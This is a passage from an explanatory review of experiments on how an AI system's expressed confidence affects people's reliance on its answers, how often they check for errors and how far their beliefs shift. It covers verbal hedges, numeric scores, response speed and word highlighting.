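Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a chatbot's wording followed its internal confidence, by reanalyzing only the ratings in which the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "sure" when it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" in between. In these ratings, people's calibration error was lower for all three models, and the discrimination gap shrank by between a third and two thirds. On trivia, people were better calibrated than the model, which tended to be underconfident.

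The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on these same ratings, which inflates the result. But the improvement remained when they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5. People scored 0.65 for discrimination and 0.20 for calibration error, compared with 0.59 and 0.26 for people who read default explanations.

Participants in the study saw "sure" on poor answers as well as good ones. The researchers removed these mismatches afterwards, so no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People might give the wording more weight if it were reliable over weeks of use.

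To build a chatbot whose wording matches the model's confidence, a developer would need the model's internal probabilities, which ordinary users don't see. The developer would first get the answer and its probability, then generate an explanation worded to suit that probability. The best cut-offs also depend on the model. The best point for switching from "somewhat sure" to "sure" was 75% for GPT-3.5 but 60% for GPT-4o mini.

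The larger constraint is how well internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds discrimination scores mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard more than half of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. A chatbot that hedged doubtful answers instead of withholding them would likewise have to hedge more than half of its right answers to keep the unhedged answers 95% accurate. Users who saw that many needless warnings might well start to ignore them.

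Wording that matches the model's confidence also can't supply knowledge that readers lack. In the experiment, it helped people recognise doubtful exam answers but didn't make their own answers more accurate. They had nothing to consult, whereas a clerk who reads "I'm not sure" can check the staff handbook.

### Confidence shown as a number

A developer could avoid the ambiguity of words by displaying a percentage. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when that percentage is too high or too low. In their first experiment, 126 people in three groups of 42 guessed whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. After each guess, they saw an AI system's suggestion with a confidence score and could change their answer. The system was right on 70% of the photographs in every group, but its average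 confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

The researchers counted switching to a wrong suggestion as misuse and failing to switch to a right one as disuse. The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, in which they warned people that the system was overconfident and told them during practice which guesses were right.

| System's average confidence | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy from using the system |
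|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| 80%, with warning and feedback | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

The paper defines misuse as a percentage of tasks, but the system was wrong on only 9 of the 30 photographs in the main task, so 41.3% must be a share of the wrong suggestions. On that reading, people switched to about 3.7 wrong suggestions on average with the overconfident system and 2.5 with the accurate one. The disuse figures look high because they seem to include photographs that people had already got right and had no need to switch on.

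When the system overstated its confidence by 10 percentage points, people therefore lost about 40% of the benefit they could have had from using it. Only 11 of the 42 people in the overconfident group noticed that the scores were too high. The group had little chance to find out, because they had practised on ten photographs without learning which answers were right. Behaviour differed significantly between the three groups, but ratings of trust did not. In Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing study, confident advisers similarly gained more in influence than in credibility ratings.

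With the warning and feedback, 74% of people recognised the overconfidence, and misuse fell. But disuse rose, and the gain in accuracy was not significantly larger than without the warning. People marked down the system as a whole, when a sensible response would have been to take about ten points off each confidence score. Their trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the predictions were as accurate as before.

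Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, also found that people accepted more recommendations, including wrong ones, when the AI system expressed high confidence. Low confidence led them to reject accurate recommendations. They also thought the system was more useful when it expressed high confidence, which gives developers who want satisfied customers some reason to keep that confidence high.

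### Speed and presumed ability

People judge how sure a machine is even when it gives no sign in words or numbers. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) ran seven experiments. In most of them, people watched a human or an artificial agent make choices and rated how confident it seemed, from 0 to 100. These ratings are different from judgments about whether the choice was right, since a person could think that a chatbot seems certain and still think it wrong.

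In the first experiment, 113 people watched another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The researchers generated both sets of choices in the same way, so the person and the robot were equally fast and accurate. On average, participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46. They also judged faster choices to be more confident, whether the person or the robot made them.

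A colleague who answers quickly may well know the answer, but a chatbot's speed can depend on how busy the servers are, so users may be judging its confidence by delays that have nothing to do with doubt. These experiments used brief choices, so they don't show how people interpret a model that spends several minutes on a problem, which could look like hesitation or care.

People rated an algorithm as more confident than a person even without seeing a robot. When the only difference was a label, "computer algorithm" or "another participant", they rated the algorithm's confidence at 57 and the person's at 48. The difference was smaller, 63 against 59, when the task was to judge which of two countries had the larger population, which is closer to what people ask chatbots. There was no overall difference when the task was to identify the emotion on a face.

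Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people think machines are confident at tasks they expect machines to do well. To test this, they showed 57 people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. They then made both algorithms 65% accurate and asked people to rate how confident each one was. The algorithm with the better record was rated 59 and the other 55, so presumed ability raised perceived confidence, but by only four points.

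Perceived confidence may also affect whether people take advice. In another of the experiments, participants made their own choice about the striped pattern, saw what an adviser had chosen, and could then switch. When the adviser disagreed with them, they switched more often if the adviser was an algorithm than if it was a person. Participants did not report how confident the adviser seemed, so they may instead have switched because they thought the algorithm was more likely to be right.

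### Greetings, habits and subject matter

In *Rel-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) reused their trivia game from *Relying on the Unreliable* to study the setting in which a phrase appears. They ran three experiments with 50 people each. Players saw only the opening of an AI's reply and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up.

One experiment compared two AIs that used the same expressions of certainty, but one began half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings raised ratings of the AI's warmth by 33% and its competence by 8%, but raised reliance on it by only 1.7%. The paper's summary reports that people rely 30% more on AIs they see as more competent. That figure compares participants who formed different opinions of the same AI, so it doesn't show that politeness, or anything else a developer might add, would raise reliance by 30%.

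An AI's usual tone made more difference. One AI alternated between strong phrases, such as "I'm certain it's", and moderate ones, such as "I'm pretty sure it's". Another mixed the same moderate phrases with doubtful ones. Players relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time when the more confident AI used them and 57% of the time when the less confident one did. They seem to have judged each phrase against the AI's habits, so "pretty sure" sounded less confident than usual from the first AI and more confident than usual from the second. This may also be why Rathi and colleagues found that people relied on hedged openings more in Japanese, where hedges are routine, than in English.

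Players still relied on the confident AI about 67% of the time across all its phrases, compared with 41% for the less confident one. These percentages are calculated from Zhou and colleagues' figures. When asked, 74% said they would like to work with the confident AI again, compared with 40% for the other. Players had no way of knowing which was more accurate, so a developer whose chatbot expressed more doubt than a rival's could lose users even if the doubt was justified.

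Reliance also depended on the subject of the question. Players relied on moderately confident replies 59% of the time for college mathematics and 50% for law, and the difference was similar for strong and doubtful phrases. The researchers suggest that people still think of computers as calculating machines, which would fit Colombatto and Fleming's results on presumed ability. A question about holiday pay involves both arithmetic and law, and a clerk who trusts the chatbot's sums may not notice that it has applied the wrong rule.

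## The same content in a hedged, plain and confident tone

In Steyvers and colleagues' main experiments, the "sure" and "not sure" explanations differed in their reasons as well as their tone. Two experiments came closer to changing only the tone, by having a language model add words such as "might" or "definitely" to a text without changing the rest. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured whether readers noticed errors. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured how much readers changed their minds.

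Both experiments had a hedged, a middle and a confident tone, but their middle tones were different.

| Tone | Park and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | "might", "perhaps", "seems" | "I'm not sure", "It is not clear" |
| Middle | "likely", "suggests", "probably" | no marker of doubt or certainty |
| Confident | "definitely", "obvious", "without doubt" | "undoubtedly", "I am confident" |

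Wu and colleagues call their middle tone "medium confidence", but it was plain assertion, the model's default way of answering. Park and colleagues say in their description of the method that their middle tone still expressed some doubt, but a note in an earlier version of their paper describes it as the text before any change of tone.

### Fewer errors flagged, the same agreement

Park and colleagues showed each of 800 people in the United States a picture and short description of one everyday situation. An AI system's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable appeared below. Half of the verdicts matched the majority view of human judges, which the researchers counted as correct, and half contradicted it.

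The reasoning either had no flaws or contained one of three deliberate flaws. An omission left out a step the verdict depended on. A contradiction made one step conflict with another. An invention, labelled a hallucination in the paper, added a detail found in neither the picture nor the description. GPT-4 then reworded the reasoning in each tone. The versions were almost the same length, so readers could not have judged one better because it was longer.

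Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments without human review.

Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged cases, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Agreement and trust hardly changed. An earlier version of the paper separates correct from wrong verdicts. Average agreement with correct verdicts was 5.16 in the hedged tone and 4.97 in the confident one, and average agreement with wrong verdicts was 2.42 in the hedged tone and 2.46 in the confident one. These figures show people checking less when the tone was confident but agreeing about as much, although the paper concludes that confident tones "inflate reliance".

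The effect of hedging is less certain than the effect of confidence. In the earlier version, people reported errors in 50.3% of neutral cases, 49.0% of hedged ones and 41.6% of confident ones, averaged across the two kinds of verdict. In the other version, they reported errors slightly more often in hedged cases than in neutral ones. They reported errors least often in confident cases in both versions.

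Agreement probably could not change much, because people already had opinions about the behaviour they were judging. When the reasoning had no flaws, they rated their agreement at 5.86 for correct verdicts and 2.54 for wrong ones. They also seem to have read more closely when they disagreed with the verdict, noticing 48% of omissions in the reasoning for wrong verdicts but only 31% for correct ones. When the verdict was correct, 42% of people who read reasoning with an omission missed it and reported high agreement or trust, compared with 11% for contradictions and 9% for inventions.

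Omissions were also the most common flaw when the researchers examined the explanations that commercial models write on their own. A payroll clerk is less able than these participants to notice a wrong verdict, because she has no moral intuition about holiday pay. An explanation that left out an exception for people who leave mid-month could look complete to her.

### Flagging less and discerning less

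The percentages for each tone appear to include reasoning with no errors, where anyone who reports an error is mistaken, so they may not show that a confident tone makes people worse at spotting errors. The confident tone may have made people report fewer errors of every kind, including errors that weren't there.

Suppose a payroll manager reviews 200 chatbot answers, of which 100 are flawed. When the answers are hedged, she flags 100 of them, 70 flawed and 30 sound. When they are confident, she flags 81. The table shows two ways this could happen.

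| | Flawed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | All answers flagged | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% | 1.05 |
| Confident, if she only flags less | 60 of 100 | 21 of 100 | 40.5% | 1.06 |
| Confident, if she discerns less | 51 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40.5% | 0.55 |

The last column uses a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise:

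discernment = z(share of flawed answers flagged) − z(share of sound answers flagged)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.52 for 70% and about −0.52 for 30%. A manager who flagged flawed and sound answers equally often would score 0, however many she flagged. The overall share of flagged answers is 40.5% in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

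The averages for each tone include clean reasoning, as Park and colleagues' figures for each type of reasoning confirm. The table gives the share of people who reported an error.

| Reasoning | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invention | 51% | 78% |
| Average of all four | 35.3% | 58.8% |
| Average of the three flawed types | 45.7% | 69.3% |
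| Average of the three tones | 35.3% | 58.6% |

The tone averages almost exactly match the average of all four types and are far below the average of the flawed types. The paper gives the rates for each combination of tone and error only in a chart, but the printed numbers allow rough estimates.

For correct verdicts, the share of people reporting an error fell from 38.3% in the neutral tone to 31.2% in the confident one. People so rarely flagged clean reasoning here that most of this fall must have come from flawed reasoning, which means they missed more real errors. If they flagged 4% of clean reasoning in both tones, they flagged about 50% of flawed reasoning in the neutral tone and 40% in the confident one, and their discernment fell from 1.74 to 1.51. But if their false alarms fell from 5% to 3%, their discernment didn't change. With 800 people spread over eight combinations of reasoning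 and verdict and three tones, only about 33 people saw each version, so the difference between 5% and 3% is less than one person.

For wrong verdicts, the share fell further, from 62.3% to 52.0%. According to the earlier version of the paper, the confident tone reduced reports of each kind of flaw by up to 10 percentage points. Even if reports of all three kinds fell by the full 10 points, reports of errors in clean reasoning would also have had to fall by about 11 points to produce the overall drop. If they fell from 32% to 21%, for example, people would have been about as good as before at telling flawed reasoning from clean reasoning. This suggests that people mostly reported fewer errors rather than becoming less discerning. The estimate is uncertain because "up to 10" is rounded and the calculation assumes groups of equal size. Some people who reported errors in "clean" reasoning behind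 a wrong verdict may also have been right, because an argument that leads to a bad conclusion usually contains something questionable.

Flagging less isn't always harmful. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to people who take advice from an AI system, and separates their ability to tell right advice from wrong from their general tendency to accept it. Let p be the person's accuracy alone and q the AI's accuracy. When the two disagree, the person accepts a share H of right advice and a share F of wrong advice. Then:

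accuracy with advice = p × q + p × (1 − q) × (1 − F) + (1 − p) × q × H

The three terms cover the cases where both are right, the person rightly rejects the advice, and the person rightly accepts it. Suppose a confident tone raises H from 60% to 70% and F from 30% to 40%, which leaves discernment unchanged. If a newcomer is right 60% of the time alone and the AI is right 90% of the time, the newcomer's accuracy with the AI rises from 79.8% to 82.8%. If an expert is right 80% of the time alone and the AI is right half the time, the expert's accuracy with the AI falls from 74% to 71%, further below the 80% the expert would get by ignoring it.

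The difference also affects what an employer should do. If a confident tone only makes reviewers flag fewer answers, requiring a fixed number of checks could make up for it. If it makes them worse at telling wrong answers from sound ones, too many of the extra flags would be on sound answers to help much, and reviewers would need better information about where errors are likely.

Park and colleagues showed both effects when they asked a language model to check the same reasoning. When asked only whether there was an error, the model found 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of clean reasoning. When the instructions defined each type of flaw, it found 79% of omissions with no increase in wrong flags, so it had become much more discerning. When the instructions told it to look for missing steps, it found 90% of omissions but flagged half of the clean reasoning. It flagged more than it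 did with the definitions, but its discernment by the measure above fell from 1.65 to 1.28.

Hedges can improve people's discernment if they appear in the right places. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges added to exactly those turns on which the AI system was wrong. People then accepted 34% of its wrong turns instead of 59%, while their acceptance of right turns hardly changed, at 74% instead of 79%. That raises discernment from about 0.6 to 1.1. But a real system can't identify its errors exactly. When the system placed hedges using its own measure of uncertainty, 13 of its 42 hedges fell on right turns, and the hedges had no significant effect on what people accepted. Park and colleagues added hedges to both sound and flawed reasoning, so their hedges couldn't help readers tell the two apart.

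### How far beliefs moved

Wu and colleagues asked 304 people in the United States to judge 24 claims each. Half were factual, such as where a past Olympics took place, and half were opinions from an online debating forum. People first used a slider from 0% to 100% to rate how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how much they agreed with an opinion. They couldn't choose 50%, so they had to take a side. They then read an AI answer and could move the slider again.

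The researchers measured two kinds of change. A switch means that the person crossed from one side of 50% to the other. A shift is the distance that the person moved towards the AI's position:

belief shift = a × (belief after − belief before), where a is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it

If the AI supports a claim and someone's estimate of the chance that it is true rises from 30% to 45%, the shift is 15 points, but the person still thinks the claim is probably false. A rise from 30% to 60% is a shift of 30 points and also a switch, because the person now thinks the claim is probably true.

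| | Hedged | Plain | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the AI, in points | 10.6 | 15.6 | 13.2 |
| More switches than after hedged answers? | – | Yes | No significant difference |
| Influence that people reported, from 0 to 100 | 56.7 | 63.1 | 61.9 |
| Judgements that moved against the AI | 22.7% | 17.6% | 17.5% |

Wu and colleagues predicted that a more confident tone would change beliefs more. Plain and highly confident answers both moved beliefs further than hedged ones, but only plain answers led to significantly more switches. The odds of a switch were about twice as high after a plain answer as after a hedged one.

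The paper describes this as an advantage for a "moderately confident" or "balanced" tone. That is misleading, because a plain answer contains no expression of doubt. The experiment shows that adding "undoubtedly" to an answer that already sounds certain doesn't make it more persuasive, and may make it less so. Developers who want persuasive chatbots therefore don't need to make the default wording more emphatic.

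It is less clear that emphasis weakens an answer. The researchers compared each tone with the hedged one but did not directly test plain answers against highly confident ones. Judging from the precision of their other estimates, the gap of 2.4 points between plain and highly confident answers is near the limit of what chance could produce. Five more switches in every 100 judgements could also account for the gap, since people who switched typically moved about 50 points.

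People were also no more likely to move against highly confident answers than against plain ones, as the last row of the table shows. That row comes from the paper's counts, which don't fit the 45% its text gives for highly confident answers. Many of these moves were misunderstandings. People misread which side the AI was on in about 10% of judgements, at similar rates in all three tones, and three quarters of those who misread it then moved the wrong way.

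The researchers may have given the plain tone an advantage by having the model write the plain answers first and then reword them to sound doubtful or certain. The rewording could have made those answers less natural. One hedged answer said "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro" and then cited an encyclopedia, so a reader could reasonably wonder why the answer was hedged when it had a source.

The AI was always right on the factual claims, though nobody told the participants. Moving towards its answers therefore always made them more accurate, and every hedge cast doubt on a correct answer. Participants' accuracy rose from 63% to 80% after they read the answers. Because none of these answers were wrong, the experiment can't show whether a confident tone leads people into error or whether people can tell good answers from bad. The researchers also excluded ten people who scored below 50% on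 the factual claims. Since agreeing with the AI meant being right, this removed some of the people who had resisted it most, including any who did so because of its tone.

Tone had the most effect on people who were unsure to begin with. When people's first answer was more than 25 points from the middle of the scale, all three tones moved them less, and the differences between tones were smaller. The payroll clerk, who asks because she doesn't know, would be among the people the wording affects most.

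### Why agreement moved in only one experiment

Wu and colleagues found that tone changed beliefs, while Park and colleagues found no change in agreement, but these results may conflict less than they seem to. Hedged and plain answers differed by 5 points on a 100-point slider, which corresponds to only 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 7. For hedged and highly confident answers, the difference would be about 0.16 points. Wu and colleagues could detect such small effects because they measured each person's belief before and after every answer. Park and colleagues asked each person once and compared groups of people who differed in their moral views, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size.

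Park and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that a confident tone can reduce checking without a noticeable rise in agreement, but not that it has no effect on agreement. An employer who relies on staff surveys could miss this drop in checking if staff report the same agreement and trust after a chatbot starts to sound more certain.

The two experiments also did not test compliance. Participants did not have to act on the AI's verdict, lost nothing by following it, and could not look up the answer elsewhere. Checking a payroll rule takes longer than clicking to report an error on a questionnaire, and a clerk may not have the time, so tone could affect real checking more or less than it affected error reports in these experiments.

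### Certainty that people resist

Great certainty can give people a reason to push back against some advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines were true. Half of the accounts contained lies. People rated each account on a slider from certain lie to certain truth, after seeing an invented AI lie detector's rating on the same scale. The researchers told some people that the detector was right 54% of the time and others 89%. People saw the detector's confidence as a slider position rather than in words, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about tone.

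The more confident the detector was, the further people's ratings were from its own. The gap was largest when it accused someone of lying. Loconte and colleagues conclude that people tend to reject highly confident predictions. But part of the gap comes from how it was measured. On a scale from 0 (certain lie) to 100 (certain truth), someone who ignored the detector and left the slider at 50 would be about 5 points from a hesitant accusation and 45 points from a very confident one.

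Adding the average differences to the detector's approximate positions gives people's final ratings, roughly. The columns headed 54% and 89% show the ratings of people who used the less accurate and more accurate detector, respectively.

| Detector's confidence | Says "lie" | 54% | 89% | Says "truth" | 54% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | 45 | 51 | 53 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Poorly confident | 36 | 51 | 47 | 65 | 65 | 69 |
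| Moderately confident | 26 | 47 | 40 | 75 | 64 | 71 |
| Confident | 16 | 43 | 41 | 85 | 72 | 76 |
| Very confident | 5 | 45 | 31 | 95 | 72 | 80 |

In most cases, people's ratings moved closer to the detector's verdict as it became more confident. With the accurate detector, their average rating of an account that it called a lie fell from 53 to 31. Their ratings stayed well short of its most extreme verdicts. With the inaccurate detector, a very confident verdict had no more effect than a confident one, whether the verdict was "lie" or "truth".

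People were right to follow the inaccurate detector only part of the way. The researchers assigned its confidence at random, so it was no more likely to be right when it expressed high confidence. When it called an account a lie, there was a 46% chance that the account was true. People's ratings of those accounts stayed between 43 and 51, which is close to ideal, though they probably hadn't worked out the odds. When the accurate detector called an account a lie, the chance that the account was true was only 11%, so people should have followed that detector much further than they did. People with the accurate detector scored 0.76 at separating true accounts from false ones, while the detector alone scored 0.90, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. The paper's claim that people "incorrectly" rejected the AI is fair for the accurate detector but not for the inaccurate one.

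People were much more reluctant to accept the detector's judgment when it said "lie" than when it said "truth". On average, their ratings were 19 points more trusting than the detector's in the first case and only 5 points less trusting in the second. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest unless they have a strong reason not to, and that they worry about the social consequences of calling someone a liar. People may also overrate their own ability to spot lies, which in earlier research was no better than chance. Those who thought they were better than the detector differed from it more. The experiment may also have encouraged caution, because every slider started in the middle and nobody was rewarded for being right.

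These results suggest that people resist strong certainty when they have a reason not to rely on the advice. People who knew that the detector was right only 54% of the time had such a reason. Similarly, people in Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing study found inaccurate advisers less credible if they were confident, but only when they could see that the advisers had been wrong. People can also resist because they trust their own judgement, rightly or wrongly, or because they worry that accepting the advice would harm someone.

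The payroll clerk probably doesn't know how often her chatbot is wrong about holiday pay, and she has no firm opinion of her own. If it says that the firm "definitely" owes nothing, following that answer harms a former colleague but doesn't feel like an accusation. Removing "definitely" probably wouldn't make her believe the answer any less, since Wu and colleagues' readers moved at least as far after plain answers, though maximizers like "definitely" might matter more in a live argument. Changing the answer to "The firm probably owes nothing" might do more to make her check, because that is close to the middle tone in which Park and colleagues' readers reported more errors.

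## Medical answers with and without "I'm not sure"

People in the experiments on tone had no way to check the moral verdicts and disputed claims they judged. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer, and let them use any source they liked. Some of these researchers later built the "Theta" chatbot.

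Most participants also saw replies from "AI system A", an invented search engine. The researchers took its text from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chose four questions it had answered correctly and four it had answered incorrectly. One group saw replies that all opened with a plain "Yes" or "No". For a second group, half of the replies opened instead with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For a third, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A fourth group had no AI. The researchers randomly chose which replies to hedge for each person, so hedges appeared on both right and wrong answers.

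| | No hedges | "I'm not sure" on half | "It's not clear" on half | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Confidence in their own answer (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Said they had searched the internet | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
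| Answered correctly when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

These figures are estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between people and between questions, so the last two rows don't average exactly to the row above them. The researchers had not planned to split the results by whether the AI's answer was right or wrong.

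People who saw "I'm not sure" agreed with the AI less, had less confidence in its answers and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges changed all three in the same direction, but by amounts that could be due to chance. Neither hedge changed how competent and honest people thought the system was. People who saw "I'm not sure" were less willing to use the system again, averaging 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges.

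People in the "I'm not sure" group also reported checking hedged replies more often. They said they had searched the internet for 34% of those replies and 23% of the others. Self-reports of checking need some caution, because people said they had read the linked sources on roughly two thirds of the questions but clicked a link on only about a third. One participant assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

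Hedges placed at random made people more accurate, even though they carried no information about which replies were wrong, probably because they sent people to better sources. The group with no AI got the most questions right and was also the fastest, at 1.6 minutes a question compared with about 2.1 for the others. The system was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made people do their own research helped. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved in the same way, those who saw unhedged replies would have got 83% right and those without the AI 77%.

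### Doubt about the system and doubt about the question

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones. They base this mostly on which type of hedge produced results significantly different from those with no hedge. When they compared the two types directly, the only significant difference was in people's willingness to use the system again.

Comparing hedged and unhedged replies within each group gives a different picture.

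| | "I'm not sure" group: unhedged replies | Hedged replies | "It's not clear" group: unhedged replies | Hedged replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 79.5% | 73.4% | 84.7% | 70.9% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was right | 92.9% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

An impersonal hedge in a reply cut agreement by 14 points, while "I'm not sure" cut it by 6, which was not statistically significant. The advantage of "I'm not sure" came mainly from the replies that had no hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the "I'm not sure" group still answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% both in the impersonal group and among people who never saw a hedge.

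A plausible explanation is that people take "I'm not sure" as doubt about the system, which makes its other answers seem less reliable too, but take "It's not clear" as doubt about that question alone. Participants' explanations fit this. When the researchers asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the "I'm not sure" group pointed to the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group were more likely to blame conflicting information or a hard question. Gaertig and Simmons similarly found that sports fans rated advisers lower for saying "I am not sure" but not for giving uncertain forecasts.

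Kim and colleagues offer another explanation, that first-person messages engage readers more. If so, we would expect a larger effect on the hedged replies themselves, which the study did not find. But each person saw only about two unhedged wrong answers, so whether doubt spreads from one reply to the next needs a separate test.

### Why people still accepted wrong answers

Saying "I'm not sure" reduced overreliance but fell well short of removing it. People whose AI used the phrase gave its wrong answer 52% of the time, compared with 67% without hedges. People who had no AI gave the same wrong answer only 35% of the time.

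Part of the reason is that half of the wrong replies had no hedge. But people also accepted 48% of the wrong replies that opened with "I'm not sure". In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time. Those players saw only the opening words, while the medical replies went on to give an explanation with citations, which could restore people's confidence. Checking a medical reply also took more effort, because it meant doing a search rather than pressing a button.

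Readers can also dismiss a hedge as something other than a sign of uncertainty. More than half of those who saw hedges thought the system had been unable to answer properly, which is a good reason to check the answer. A few thought it was avoiding liability, following a rule about medical advice or trying to seem human. Someone who takes "I'm not sure" as a legal formality has no more reason to check the answer than if the phrase weren't there.

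Wu and colleagues' experiment on tone later confirmed that hedged answers have less influence than plain ones. It could not confirm the gain in accuracy, because none of its factual answers were wrong.

### Losing correct advice along with wrong advice

One objection to hedging is that it may also lead people to reject correct advice. The medical experiment gives mixed evidence on this. On the questions the AI got right, people in the groups that saw hedges did at least as well as those who saw none. But comparing individual replies showed a loss. An impersonal hedge on a right answer cut the share of people who answered correctly from 95% to 83%. "I'm not sure" cut it by 3 or 4 points, depending on which of the paper's two figures for unhedged replies is correct.

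*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested the same objection on other ways of making people cautious. Its 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first, then again after reading advice from GPT-4o, with a small bonus for being right. The researchers made good and bad advice equally common on the logic questions.

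One group read the ordinary advice. A second read the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw words highlighted in red or pink if the model had assigned them a low probability. A fourth read an argument that implied an answer without stating it. None of these was a verbal hedge like "I'm not sure", so the experiment tests the general worry about caution, not the effect of that phrase.

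The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied, not stated | 58% | 37% |

In line with the objection, people who saw highlighting or implied answers were less likely to follow advice, whether it was wrong or right. The drops for right advice were not statistically significant, but each group answered only about 200 logic questions, so a fall of 14 points is hard to dismiss. With highlighting, people also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

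The objection doesn't seem to apply to the disclaimer, because people followed more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice. Bo and colleagues report that it was the only change that significantly improved the ratio between the two, but it would be a mistake to conclude much from this.

The same paper makes 36 such comparisons, so one or two would look significant by chance, and this one was barely significant (p = 0.04). The jar task also didn't show the improvement. People given the disclaimer in that task adopted the AI's number outright less often, whether it was good (39%, down from 47%) or bad (21%, down from 32%).

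None of the three changes significantly improved people's final accuracy on either task. People got 36% of the logic questions right on their own and 46% with advice. They would have gotten 62% right if they had always known when to follow the advice.

### Marking words, steps or the whole answer

A long answer can be mostly right but wrong in one place, so a single "I'm not sure" at the top gives the reader little idea which part to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether marking uncertainty more precisely would help. Their 192 participants, most of them graduates, answered eight medical questions from the same source Kim and colleagues used. The AI was again right on four, and participants could open its links or search the web from the same screen.

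A quarter of the participants saw no information about uncertainty. Another quarter saw one bar showing how uncertain the model was about the whole answer. The third group saw a diagram of the argument, with a score for the main claim and for each point that supported or opposed it, which the paper calls relation-level uncertainty. The last group saw words shaded red according to how low a probability the model gave them.

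| | No marking | Whole answer | Steps of the argument | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Confidence in their own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

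Shading single words raised agreement with right and wrong answers by about the same amount, so it didn't help people tell them apart. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people. A reader who sees a few red words may conclude that the rest is sound. But the shading shows how predictable each word was, and a word can be hard to predict just because "doctor" and "physician" would both fit, even when the medical fact is not in doubt. A false statement can also be made up of highly predictable words.

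In Bo and colleagues' experiment, a similar kind of highlighting made people follow advice less. The two experiments differed in several ways that could matter. Bo and colleagues had people commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while the medical participants had no answer of their own. The medical participants could also hide the shading on all but the most uncertain words. Until someone tests these differences, a developer can't predict whether highlighting will make users more or less careful.

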